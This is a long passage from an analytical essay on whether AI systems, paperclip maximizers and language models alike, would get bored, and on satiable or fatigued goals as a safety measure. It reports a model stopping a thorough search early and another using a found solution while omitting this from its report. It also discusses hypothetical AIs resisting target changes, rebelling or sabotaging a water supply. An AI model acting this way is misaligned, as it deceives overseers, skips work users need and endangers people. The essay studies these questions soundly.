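There is some evidence that models drift. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment in which copies of an older model, LLaMA-2-70B, drifted from their assigned personalities within eight rounds of talking to each other. Other researchers found a pattern of activity inside models that tracks how much they are behaving like an assistant. This pattern shifted during long conversations, especially ones in which the model reflected on itself.

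One of Opus 4.5's replies also fits this explanation. It began with a label for a human speaker and a note that the conversation was over, as though the model were writing a transcript and had reached the end. wyatt_walls doubted that this was an attractor.

The researchers who compared models from several companies tested the idea using OLMo, whose developers publish versions saved at different stages of training. Early in the training on example conversations, copies of OLMo sent each other offers of help with a growing chain of postscripts. Towards the end of that stage, every conversation ended in word-for-word repetition. After OLMo had trained on pairs of better and worse answers, the conversations became varied again and included a programming tutorial and a fantasy story that kept moving forward. Late in a stage of reinforcement learning, four out of five conversations ended in brief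 meditative phrases.

If the models were only falling back on what they had learned before assistant training, later training shouldn't have changed the endings so much. The endless offers of help are also hard to explain this way, since they sound like an assistant. However, each stage had only five conversations, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The finished versions of OLMo had no single characteristic ending.

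#### Does the trained character decide?

Alternatively, the endings may come from the character a company trains its model to play. The writer nostalgebraist argues that companies never fully define this character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its original training text and its assistant training. As Ko and Geiping describe this view, a model with no human to talk to defaults to whatever behavior its training reinforced most.

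This idea explains the differences between models better than the other two do. Anthropic's models went from expressing bliss to trading emoji to repeating goodbyes as the company changed its training, and GPT-5.2 designs systems much as it might for a customer. When a character trained to be warm, curious and open about its own nature talks to a copy of itself, the two might well end up discussing consciousness and thanking each other at length.

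Character alone doesn't easily explain why models from four companies reached similar meditative endings in the experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues. The models could all have learned from similar spiritual writing or from each other's output, and they all received the same suggestive instruction.

These explanations work best together. The character and the instruction probably set the direction of the conversation, and feedback between the copies takes it much further than either copy would go with a human. Text repetition takes over at the end, once the messages are short and alike.

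#### Do the models like it?

It is also possible that Claude steered towards bliss because it wanted to be there. Anthropic showed Opus 4 some of the transcripts and asked it to interpret them. Opus 4 said that, if it had experiences at all, these were positive, joyful states, and that the conversations should continue.

That is weak evidence of a desire, because Opus 4 would probably say something similar about many other pleasant conversations that it never steers towards. The early endings are more direct evidence against a desire, since a model that was deliberately steering towards bliss would have no obvious reason to end the conversation after seven turns, just before getting there.

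### Are the models bored?

Someone who makes the boredom objection could cite these transcripts as support. Claude models often write that they want to stop. In one conversation with Grok, a Claude Sonnet model helped invent an imaginary color and a solemn ritual to honor it. Several turns later, the Claude model wrote that they were going over their own output and losing what makes real novelty possible. It suggested ending the conversation, but the two models then sent the same line of symbols back and forth.

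Functional boredom should push an agent towards another activity, but these models seldom find one. Anthropic reports that in some conversations the copies begin by inventing a small task or question, but drop it within a few turns. They then either signal that the conversation should end or start repeating themselves. Two bored people on a train would probably change the subject or play cards. If the models' behaviour resembles any human state, it seems closer to apathy than to boredom.

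The repeated goodbyes are partly a product of the experiment. A person can hang up, but the program keeps prompting a model for replies after it has said goodbye. Even if the model sends only an emoji or a blank message, its partner has to respond. Much of the repetition may happen just because neither model can end the conversation.

The conversations that Opus 4 could end are therefore better evidence, since it chose to leave. But a model could end a conversation after seven turns without being bored. The human conversations in its training text also end, often with thanks, and it may have learned to do the same.

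Mythos Preview's behavior supports the alternative explanation that a model ends conversations out of habit rather than boredom. Anthropic found that it tended to wind down conversations sooner than human users expected, even on subjects that seemed to engage it. When one user pointed this out, Mythos Preview described a pressure to finish its paragraph and deliberately stopped mid-sentence. A fairer test would let a model leave whenever it chose and compare dull conversations with interesting ones. Boredom should make it leave the dull ones sooner, while a habit of wrapping up would make it leave both.

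Some models also stay on one subject for a long time. In one of the conversations recorded by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, two copies of Grok 4.3 followed a lawsuit about a flood through hearings, appeals and sanctions. They began message after message with "Let's stay inside the flood docket". There was always a new court date, so in one sense they never repeated themselves, but most readers would have wanted to stop long before the models did.

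### Does having something to do make a difference?

Anthropic says its models lacked "directedness in the absence of an external objective" in these conversations. A few experiments suggest that even a modest objective can change the result. All five of DeepSeek V4 Flash's ordinary conversations, which opened with "Hello!", reached bliss. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues kept the same free instruction but opened with an arithmetic problem, none of the three conversations did.

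GPT-5.2 also stayed on one subject when researchers both told it to talk about climbing and kept the rules against designing systems. Neither instruction had been enough on its own. In all three attempts, the copies were still discussing climbing in great technical detail at the end, including how a foot slips, how that overloads a hand, and which adjustment to make first.

The task-based tests of Opus 4 come closest to what the boredom objection predicts. In about 13% of them, a model with a job ended up writing spiritual poetry. A paperclip maximizer that did this would be harmless, at least while it was writing poetry. But Opus 4 also drifted into bliss when it had no task, so there is little reason to think it was tired of the task. The job was also a role in a conversation, with another program replying to every message, and Opus 4 may never have wanted the result for its own sake.

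If two copies of a paperclip maximizer talked to each other, their goal would give them a topic, such as where to find iron. Each could judge a message by whether it led to more paperclips. Once they had agreed on a plan, continuing to thank each other would only delay carrying it out.

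## Do language models act bored when given dull work?

The strongest version of the boredom objection today is based on how real AIs are made. An ideal maximizer may have no reason to get bored, but nobody has built one. Companies have built language models, which learn from human writing, and people write a lot about being bored. If a model picks up boredom from that writing, an AI built on that model might tire of making paperclips.

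### Could an AI inherit boredom from human writing?

A language model has to learn something about what bores night guards, and what they do about it, to predict the next line of a night guard's diary. Its developer then trains it to play a helpful assistant, a character the model presumably builds from the human characters it has learned. If the result is a lot like a clever, curious person, it may react to dull work as such a person would, which would be functional boredom whether or not the model felt anything.

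Yudkowsky and Soares's main answer to the objection is that caring about fun is an accident of human ancestry. This version avoids that answer because a model could pick up the same trait from humans without sharing their ancestry.

But a model can predict boredom without getting bored. Its training text also includes monks who have said the same prayers every day for 50 years, and it can write convincingly as either such a monk or a bored guard. Later training strongly influences which of them the assistant resembles, and companies have a reason to want assistants that finish dull jobs. Repetition loops also show that a model can learn from human writing without learning the human dislike of writing the same sentence twice.

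"Acting bored" can mean different things. A clerk who has to enter 5,000 receipts into a spreadsheet might complain, say he would rather do something else, or start skipping receipts and go home early. Plenty of people complain about a dull job but do it well for 40 years. The boredom objection depends on the AI stopping, so complaints and preferences support it only if they lead to quitting or careless work.

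### What happens if a user just keeps saying "hi"?

One popular way to bore a chatbot is to send it the word "hi" over and over. Anthropic describes how several of its Claude models reacted:

| Claude model | Reaction to repeated "hi" |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 | Got irritated, warned that it would stop replying, then wrote only "[No response]" |
| Opus 3 | Treated the exchange as a meditative ritual and invited the user to move on when ready |
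| Opus 4 | Gave a fun fact about each number as the count went up |
| Opus 4.6 | Wrote musical parodies |

These are anecdotes, and another attempt with the same model might have gone differently. Anthropic first studied the reaction at scale in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, and found a fairly consistent pattern. For about seven turns, the model was confused and commented on the repetition. Then it chose a way to entertain itself, such as a story, a series of fun facts or a newsletter, and made it increasingly elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. In one conversation, 11 animals from the land of "Hi-topia" went on a quest to defeat a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". The climax often came at a round number, and the model had often foreshadowed it. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji, or just "hi".

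This looks a lot like what a bored person would do. Mythos Preview produced new ways of answering "hi", much as Rawls's prisoner, who has nothing better to do, invents new ways of tying his shoelaces. It often prompted the user to say something else, and described how enthusiastically it would answer any other message.

At other times, though, the model encouraged the user to send another "hi", which would be odd if it wanted the conversation to change. A simpler explanation is that it was trying to please the user. Someone who has typed "hi" 30 times probably wants to see what the chatbot will do, and a good story is a better answer than a 30th "Hello, how can I help?" The replies may also have grown more elaborate because each one built on those before it, as in the self-conversations that drifted into bliss or goodbyes.

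Differences between models also complicate the inheritance argument. Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 3 came from the same company and probably learned from much of the same human writing, but one took offense and the other meditated. If those anecdotes are typical, human writing provides a range of possible reactions, and a model's later training helps determine which one users see.

Only Sonnet 3.5 did anything like quitting, but nobody had asked it to produce anything, so it had no job to quit. A better test of the boredom objection would give models dull work that somebody needs done.

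### Do models prefer interesting work?

Anthropic measured which tasks Mythos Preview prefers by giving it pairs of tasks and asking it to complete the one it preferred. Most of the 3,600 tasks were based on real uses of Claude, such as coding, writing and answering questions. Anthropic used the choices to give each task an Elo rating, the kind that ranks chess players by whom they beat. Another AI scored each task on seven qualities, including how difficult, helpful and harmless it was.

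The ratings depended most on those three qualities. Mythos Preview preferred harder tasks, and its ratings correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any earlier model Anthropic tested. The hard tasks also tended to be novel and complex, so Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantial over trivial work.

Some follow-up tests support this interpretation. Mythos Preview liked inventing languages, but was much less keen when Anthropic reduced the task to making a simple vocabulary list. It liked inventing new kinds of music, mathematics or ecosystems just as much as languages, so the subject didn't seem to matter. It also chose to design an artwork about how an animal senses the world rather than a cheap water filter. It acknowledged that the filter was more useful but called the artwork "genuinely captivating".

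The water filter is the best example here of a model putting interest ahead of usefulness, and it wasn't an isolated case. Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview which tasks would be most helpful, and that ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with its ranking of the tasks it preferred, where 1 would be a perfect match. Other versions of the question, such as asking which task seemed most enjoyable, gave correlations of 0.73 to 0.89.

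In June 2026, Anthropic described a more careful test of a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic generated families of tasks in which only one quality varied and checked how often the model chose each version over a fixed set of other tasks. Mythos 5 had the strongest overall preference for difficulty so far, but its interest fell for the hardest tasks, as every other tested model's did. It also preferred inventing things to looking them up, and the more invention a task involved, the more the model liked it.

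People show a similar pattern, since they can be bored by tasks that are too hard or too easy. But a model might avoid the hardest tasks simply because it expects to fail.

Anthropic says that the link between preference and difficulty appears to get stronger as its models become more capable, which fits Lumpenspace's argument that the cleverest minds tend to be the most curious. However, these are all Claude models, and Anthropic changes their training as well as their abilities. The trend had also stalled by September, when Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had only a slight preference for difficult tasks and disliked the hardest ones more than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5.1 was more attracted to high-stakes work, and it liked having a say in how to do a task slightly more than earlier models did. thezvi wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the welfare assessment of Mythos 5.2, which came out in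 November, had few surprises.

None of this shows that repetition bores the models. How difficult or creative a task is doesn't determine whether it is repetitive. An easy task can be new, and writing a 500th slogan for the same soap is repetitive even though it is creative. The models were also choosing what to do next, not reacting to a task they had been doing for hours. A person who would rather paint than file papers has a preference, but isn't bored until the filing becomes tedious. To test for boredom, researchers could give a model the same task 500 times in one conversation, offer it a different task after each repetition, and see whether it became more likely to switch.

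The models' dislikes don't fit boredom very well either. Their lowest-rated tasks were harmful, such as sabotaging a customer's car or spreading disinformation, and harmful tasks can be exciting. Whatever these models inherited from human writing, their training has made them care more about avoiding harm than avoiding tedium.

### Do models quit dull jobs early?

Anthropic found a few cases of Mythos 5 stopping work too soon. In one, its instructions were to take its time and search a collection of papers thoroughly for a survey. It ran one search, reported that there were no relevant papers and stopped. If a human assistant did this, a manager would probably assume they were bored or lazy.

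Anthropic looked for another explanation using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short phrases. The phrases were about running out of tokens, but the model had 2.43 million left for the task. The model may have stopped because it wrongly associated its situation with running out of tokens.

In the other case, Mythos 5 was in the middle of a very long session of speeding up a piece of code. It never mentioned being tired, but the tool produced phrases such as "I'm tired, risk of errors increases" around the points where the model decided whether to go on. When the model decided to stop, the tool's output included references to diminishing returns and "visual fatigue".

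A model has no eyes to tire when it reads text. If the tool is accurate, the model could only have picked up "visual fatigue" from people, and it may have affected when the model stopped working. That would be a small example of the inheritance argument, though with fatigue instead of boredom. The model seemed worried about making mistakes, whereas a bored programmer wants to work on something else.

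But Anthropic warns that the tool can produce made-up output, and that its phrases show only what the model associates with its situation, not what the model is thinking or acting on. The model might associate a long coding session with tired programmers without being tired itself. Diminishing returns would also be a sensible reason to stop, whether or not the model was tired.

Anthropic also monitors the network for patterns of activity that match particular emotions. The pattern for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a coding task in which Mythos 5 had found the finished solution in the project's history. The instructions didn't forbid looking at the solution, so the model used it, then gave the user a report that didn't mention it. One example can't show that boredom leads to cheating, and the phrases from the translation tool were about satisfying whoever was grading the work.

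Anthropic picked out these cases because they were strange, so we can't infer from them how often models quit early. Its analysis of ordinary use, which is more representative, used AI to judge the model's apparent mood in 40,000 conversations in the Claude app and 40,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The AI rated the mood negative in 2.1% of the conversations and 1.4% of the sessions. Most of the negative mood came from problems such as inaccurate answers, technical failures or the model doing something without permission. Dull work wasn't among the causes Anthropic listed, though its method leaves out rare causes.

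Models also react more strongly to failure in training and testing. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved, the model wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck" several times, and activity associated with desperation rose. This looks more like frustration than boredom, and the model kept trying even after saying that it was giving up.

### Can an AI do a million dull steps?

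In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues gave AI a task that would bore almost anyone. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes how their system solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes

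2ⁿ − 1 moves

The puzzle had 20 disks, so it took 1,048,575 moves. A person making one move per second without sleeping would need 12 days. The moves follow a simple rule, which the researchers included in the instructions, so there was nothing to discover. The system made every move correctly.

A single language model working through the whole puzzle would almost certainly have failed. If it got each move right 99.99% of the time, it would have about a 90% chance of making 1,000 correct moves in a row, but only a 37% chance of making 10,000. To have an even chance of finishing the puzzle, it could average no more than about one mistake in every 1.5 million moves.

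Meyerson and colleagues solved this by asking for one move at a time. Each request gave a fresh copy of the model the current position but not the long history behind it. Several copies answered the same question, and the system accepted a move once it was a set number of votes ahead of any other. The system also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, which were signs that a copy's reasoning had gone wrong.

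Voting helps more than one might expect. Suppose each copy is right 99% of the time and, in the worst case, all the wrong copies choose the same wrong move. If a move has to lead by k votes to win, the chance that the wrong one wins is

1 / (1 + 99ᵏ)

The chance of a mistake at each step is 1 in 100 with a lead of one vote and about 1 in 96 million with a lead of four. The lead of four gives the system a 99% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake.

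This doesn't show that language models are immune to boredom. Each copy made only one move and had no way of knowing how many had come before, so it couldn't have got tired of the task.

The objection that a goal-maximizing AI would get bored of a repetitive goal has a serious problem even if language models do inherit boredom, because a system can keep boredom from building up by giving each small piece of work to a fresh copy. Human employers can't do this, because a worker remembers yesterday's shift. An AI with the goal of making paperclips could run its factories this way, and would have good reason to if boredom were slowing production.

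### Why do models get worse over a long run?

When one copy has to keep going, its accuracy often falls, much as a bored worker's would. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this with a dull task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, a model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no new knowledge or planning, but many models became less accurate as the turns went by.

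To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When they filled it with mistakes, the model made more mistakes itself. A language model continues the text in front of it, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more. Boredom doesn't explain the result, because adding up numbers is just as dull whether the earlier totals were right or wrong. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were mostly unaffected by the earlier mistakes.

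Accuracy also fell when the record contained no mistakes, and here boredom is harder to rule out. The usual explanation is that models use information less reliably as the text gets longer. Researchers could test this by comparing a long record of identical sums with an equally long record of varied, interesting work. The model should do worse after the sums if it is getting bored, but about as badly after both if length is the problem.

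Another clue is how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. It will complete 90% of one-hour tasks but only about 35% of ten-hour tasks, even though it is no more careless in the tenth hour than in the first. A bored agent should become more careless as time passes, so its success rate should drop faster than this.

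In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that a simple model with a constant risk of failure fitted fairly well with results from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. This suggests that agents fail at long tasks mainly because long tasks offer more chances to fail. But METR's tasks were mostly varied software problems and weren't designed to be boring.

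### Could a model feel bored?

Language models can be asked whether dull work bores them, but by their own account their answers aren't reliable. Anthropic had an AI interview Mythos 5.1 about 25 times on each of 41 questions about its situation. 94% of the model's responses included the caveat that it might be answering positively only because of its training, and 90% included the caveat that it wasn't good at observing its own internal states. Anthropic thinks the model may have learned the first caveat from its training data, so even these doubts are hard to interpret.

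A complaint would have the same problem. A model that wrote "I'm so bored" after 300 receipts might be reporting a feeling or just writing what people usually write in that situation. Learning from human text makes boredom more plausible in a language model, but it also makes the model's reports of boredom weaker evidence.

Measuring activity inside the network avoids some of this difficulty. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the activity patterns for "indifferent" and "resigned" were stronger before tasks that the model rated low. When Anthropic asked the model to rank tasks by helpfulness, the pattern for "bored" was stronger before the tasks it ranked low. People also find a task less boring when they see its point, as in the experiment where doing well earned money for charity.

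However, a pattern like this may show only that the network is representing the idea of boredom, as it might when writing a story about a bored clerk. Mythos Preview wrote a riddle about a researcher who finds a pattern for loneliness. She asks "is the model lonely, or does it just represent loneliness?" and her colleague replies by asking where the difference is stored. Nobody yet knows how to answer that for boredom either. We can still test whether a model slows down, switches tasks or quits. So far, the evidence that some models prefer interesting work is much stronger than the evidence that dull work makes them stop.

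## Would a bored AI be a safer AI?

A powerful AI that got bored and gave up what it was doing would be safer for people only if it gave up early enough and then did something better for them.

### Would it get bored in time?

Boredom might come too late to prevent harm, because the most dangerous part of a paperclip maximizer's work, gaining control of the world's resources, is also the most varied. Boredom wouldn't undo the harm either. An AI that lost interest in paperclips after melting down a city's bridges would have no particular reason to rebuild them.

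An AI that got bored very quickly might be safer. Taking over the world would probably require years of patient work, and an AI that dropped every project after a week might never manage it. But it would also be useless for most of what companies want from AI, so its developers would have a strong reason to train the boredom out of it.

The AI's next pursuit may be no better. Suppose each pursuit has a 10% chance of being disastrous for people. An AI that keeps its first pursuit has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, but one that goes through ten has only about a 35% chance. Elpidorou had a similar worry about what bored machines might do for stimulation.

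The same numbers support the objection when the AI is already pursuing something disastrous, because its next pursuit has a 90% chance of being an improvement. Boredom is still dangerous in an AI that has started well.

### What if the goal is a good one?

An AI whose final goal is to keep a city's drinking water safe might test a sample every minute and find nearly every one clean. If repetition weakens final goals, this AI should lose interest after a few million clean samples, perhaps long before a paperclip maximizer that is designing spacecraft.

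Someone could answer that the two losses aren't equally bad. People can notice that the water AI has quit and start another one, but a paperclip maximizer that doesn't quit may leave nobody alive. It could be worth having many helpful AIs give up in order to stop one harmful AI, just as people accept that an elevator's emergency brakes will occasionally trap them between floors.

This is a good argument for having a brake. But an elevator's brake engages when the elevator falls too fast, whereas an AI would get bored because its work was monotonous, which has little to do with danger. An off switch or a time limit would be a better brake because it wouldn't depend on what the AI found dull. A bored AI might also try to make its job more interesting. For example, the water AI could let a little sewage into the reservoir so that it could track down the source.

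### Could it hand the work to other machines?

People who were bored with scrubbing clothes still wanted clean ones, so they built washing machines. An AI bored with making paperclips could similarly build factories that run without its attention, or give each small job to a fresh copy of itself, as the system that solved the million-step puzzle did.

The objector can answer that this works only if the AI still wants paperclips. If boredom removes the final goal as well as the interest in the work, the AI has no reason to build the factories.

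By the time a paperclip maximizer got bored, it might already have built automated factories, since it would automate its work as early as it could. If it then stopped caring about paperclips, it would also stop caring whether the factories kept running. Similarly, someone who loses interest in a newsletter they run may leave the automatic emails going for years. The AI would shut the factories down only if they got in the way of whatever it wanted next.

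### Would it remove its own boredom?

A student who expects to get bored while revising for an exam might give her phone to a friend for the afternoon. An AI that could edit its own program might go further and delete the boredom itself, and it would have a good reason to if boredom only got in the way of its final goal.

The objector's best answer is that the AI might value novelty for its own sake, as people do. Suppose the AI will make 90 paperclips and have 10 new experiences a day if it keeps its taste for novelty, or make 100 paperclips and have no new experiences if it deletes that taste. If it values a new experience as much as two paperclips, keeping the taste is worth 110 paperclips a day and deleting it is worth 100, so the AI keeps it. If it values a new experience half as much as a paperclip, keeping the taste is worth 95, so the AI deletes it.

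An AI of the first kind would try to stop anyone from removing its boredom, and wouldn't remove it itself. This is the most favorable case for the objection, but the boredom still doesn't make people safe, because the AI goes on making 90 paperclips a day.

### Could designers build in fatigue?

An AI may not get bored in a helpful way by itself, so designers could try to give it limits. In *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017), Mark Muraven, a psychologist at the University at Albany, proposes copying the way people move between goals. He points out that people rarely pursue one goal and neglect everything else, and that others usually consider them ill when they do.

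In Muraven's account, a person has several basic goals that often conflict, such as staying alive, feeling competent and having friends. To get anything done, she has to pick one and hold back the others. Holding them back takes effort, and she gets worse at it the longer she does it, until she switches to another goal. Muraven calls this goal fatigue and thinks an AI should have it too.

As an invented example, suppose an AI has a 1% chance of switching goals in its first hour of making paperclips, 2% in its second, 3% in its third and so on. It would have a 57% chance of still making paperclips after 10 hours and a 10% chance after 20. If the chance of switching stayed at 1% an hour, those figures would be 90% and 82%.

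This is functional boredom, and it is stronger than the kind that only helps an agent explore. Muraven wants the AI to switch goals even when its current one is more important and the work is pleasant and going well. He notes that people take breaks from making art, playing video games and even using heroin.

Muraven's proposal relies on research suggesting that self-control weakens with use, but when 23 laboratories jointly tried to reproduce the effect in 2016, they found almost none. The failed replication matters less for an AI, since engineers could program this kind of fatigue into a machine whether or not people have it.

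The larger problem is that fatigue interrupts a goal without removing it. If an AI has five goals and one is harmful, fatigue might limit the AI to spending a fifth of its time on the harmful one, so damage that would have taken ten years would take fifty. Muraven expects the competing goals to correct a badly specified one in the long run, but they can't if the damage is permanent.

The AI might not need to alternate between goals, either. Muraven says people look for actions that serve several goals at once, such as studying in a group to help both their grades and their friendships. For a powerful AI, acquiring money and computers would serve nearly any set of goals, so it could keep doing that however often it switched goals. He also suggests letting the AI ignore its fatigue, at least temporarily, when a goal is important enough, and a paperclip-making AI would probably consider making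 paperclips that important.

### What if an AI could have enough?

Another approach is to give the AI a goal it can satisfy. Animals have many needs like this. A body temperature of 37°C is good for a person, and 47°C is fatal. Homeostasis is the process of keeping such things near the right level. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), Roland Pihlakas argues that AIs should have several goals of this kind and balance them against each other.

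One simple way to score such an AI is

score = −[w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + w₂(x₂ − t₂)² + …]

where each x is the current amount of something, t is the target and w is how much that target matters. Suppose the first target is 100 paperclips and its w is 1. With 90 paperclips, the AI loses 100 points. With 100 it loses nothing, and with 110 it loses 100 points again. A million paperclips would be far worse than none.

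Squaring each goal's shortfall makes the AI focus on the goal furthest from its target. If it is 10 paperclips short, the next paperclip is worth 19 points. If it is 2 short, the next is worth only 3, so it may do better to work on something else. Once it has met every target, it can sit idle.

Pihlakas also expects such an AI to accept new targets and let people switch it off, because it has less to lose than a maximizer. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, because an AI that wants there to be 100 paperclips at all times has a reason to stop anyone from stealing them, melting them or changing the target to 50. Pihlakas acknowledges that the details still need work and testing.

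A milder limit makes each extra unit worth less than the last, but still worth something. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to value resources this way, so that they would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. If such an AI turned out to have bad goals, people might be able to pay it not to rebel, because it would prefer a likely, modest payment to a smaller chance of winning a rebellion.

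The paperclip maximizer, by contrast, would choose a 50% chance of 1,000 paperclips over a certain 400. An AI that valued paperclips by the square root of their number would take the 400, because it would value them at 20 and the gamble at about 15.8. It would still want more paperclips, though. The plan also works only if the AI believes that people will pay.

### Is having enough the same as being bored?

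An AI that stops at 100 paperclips may look bored, but it is satiated. Satiation depends on how many paperclips there are, while boredom depends on what the AI has been doing. The two come apart when something unexpected happens:

| Event | Satiable AI with a target of 100 | Bored AI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else delivers 100 paperclips before it starts | Has no work to do | Isn't bored, because it hasn't made any |
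| It has made 50 and the work is getting tedious | Keeps going | May stop |
| It finishes, then someone takes 20 away | Goes back and makes 20 more | May not bother |

People often confuse boredom with a competing need because either can make an agent move on. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), simulated agents moved around a grid with several resources and had to keep their internal level of each one near a target. If an agent stayed at a spot rich in one resource, its other levels kept falling. It would then leave because it was running low on something else, though an observer might think it was bored.

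Designers can also combine the two by making novelty one of the needs. Pihlakas gives the example of a person who has had enough novelty for today but will want more tomorrow. An AI with that need would have something like human boredom, but it could satisfy the need and return to its other goals the same day.

Satiation has a safety advantage over boredom, because designers can choose where the AI stops instead of guessing how many paperclips it will make before it gets bored. But they have to choose well, because a satiable AI with a target of a trillion trillion paperclips would be about as dangerous as one with no limit.

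### Would an AI ever finish counting to a million?

Even a fixed target might not make the AI stop. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling an AI to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes and counts them, but it can't be completely certain it counted correctly. It might have false memories, or have hallucinated the whole job. Another count would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded, so it counts again, and perhaps builds more and more computers to help.

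Suppose the AI is 99% sure of its first count, and each recount removes 90% of the remaining doubt. The first recount adds 0.9 percentage points of certainty, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so if the AI cares about nothing else, even the hundredth recount is worth doing.

Boredom would be quite useful here, since few jobs are duller than recounting a million paperclips. But the AI could build a counting machine.

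Critics of Bostrom's argument point out that people don't behave like this, partly because they have other things to do. If each recount sets back the AI's other goals by as much as 0.01 percentage points of certainty is worth, the AI should recount twice and stop, because a third recount would add only 0.009 points. So the worry is mainly about an AI with one goal. But balanced goals help only if checking really does set back the other goals. Pihlakas warns that an AI with too strong a safety goal might use up the universe verifying that it had never hurt anyone, and suggests that the value of safety checks should level off too.

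A deadline may also help. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. He argues that it has no reason to hoard resources or make itself smarter, because that would delay the milk. But once it has delivered the milk, it could spend forever confirming that it had. If its goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing it does after ten minutes can affect whether it meets that goal. A deadline is a good solution for small jobs, as long as the AI can't do much damage before then.

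Repeating the goal might have a similar effect. An AI that has to make exactly 10 million paperclips every year could take over the planet to check this year's total, but that might provoke people to fight back and disrupt next year's production. After thousands of recounts, that disruption is more likely than a mistake in the total, so the AI should stop recounting.

This argument is weaker than the one about deadlines because it depends on people still being able to fight back. A yearly goal also never ends, so an AI that saw people as a threat to next year's paperclips would have a lasting reason to get rid of the threat.

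### Can language models keep two goals in balance?

All these proposals assume that an AI would stick to the limits its designers gave it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested something close to this assumption with two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They ran each test ten times, with 100 steps per run, and published a revised account in 2026.

In the simplest test of balance, a model had to keep one internal level near 100. At each step it chose how many potatoes to eat. Eating raised the level, and a random change then moved it up or down. The model could see its earlier choices and their rewards. Both models usually did well, including by eating nothing when the level was too high.

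With two separate levels to maintain, both models often began well and then pushed one level far past its target. In another test, they had to divide ten units per step between two resources, and each resource was worth less the more of it they had collected. The best strategy was to keep the totals about equal. These are some of the results after 100 steps:

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
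| Two targets of 100 | GPT-4o mini | 3 above one target, 10,978 above the other |
| Two targets of 100 | GPT-4o mini | 5 above one target, 227 above the other |
| Two resources | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,076 of one, 154 of the other |
| Two resources, with a hint to balance them | GPT-4o mini | 125 of one, 1,105 of the other |
| Two resources, with a hint to balance them | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 659 of one, 571 of the other |

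In the third row, the model's last ten units increased the larger total by less than 1%, but would have increased the smaller one by more than 6%.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate what can go wrong and don't report how often each failure happened. In some runs, the models kept their balance to the end. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an earlier account of the same research by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that the hint helped a lot, but that a model that lost its balance usually didn't recover. According to Pihlakas's *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (2025), the model carried on even after the rewards on the screen turned negative.

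#### Were the models bored?

One explanation Pihlakas and colleagues suggest is that a long, repetitive task pushes a model into a state like human stress, boredom or tiredness. They cite an experiment with stressful prompts, which didn't test boredom. Boredom also fits the results poorly, because a bored agent should try something different, but these models did more and more of the same thing. The models also handled the test with one level well, though it was at least as dull as the test with two.

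They also suggest that the models were copying their own earlier choices. In the run that ended 10,978 above its target, GPT-4o mini chose to consume 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. With a few interruptions, it kept adding 5 until it reached 325. This looks more like continuing a list of numbers than regulating a quantity. In a different test, where the model harvested potatoes that grew back, it settled into a repeating cycle of taking 2, 3, then 4, even when the field was full and it could have taken more.

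Like boredom, copying does not easily explain why one level was so much easier than two, which the abstract of *BioBlue* calls an open question. In the *Blueprint*, Pihlakas proposes several further tests, including prompts that make a model act bored and a version that hides the record of earlier steps. A model needs only the current levels to choose correctly, so if hiding the record fixed the problem, something in the record must have been causing it.

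These were small models from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. The tests also gave the models their targets in a written instruction, which is different from training an AI to want balance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that ordinary training rewards models for collecting whatever is easiest to get, and that rewards which level off or penalize excess would teach them to keep a balance. They didn't test this idea, because their experiment didn't involve training any models.
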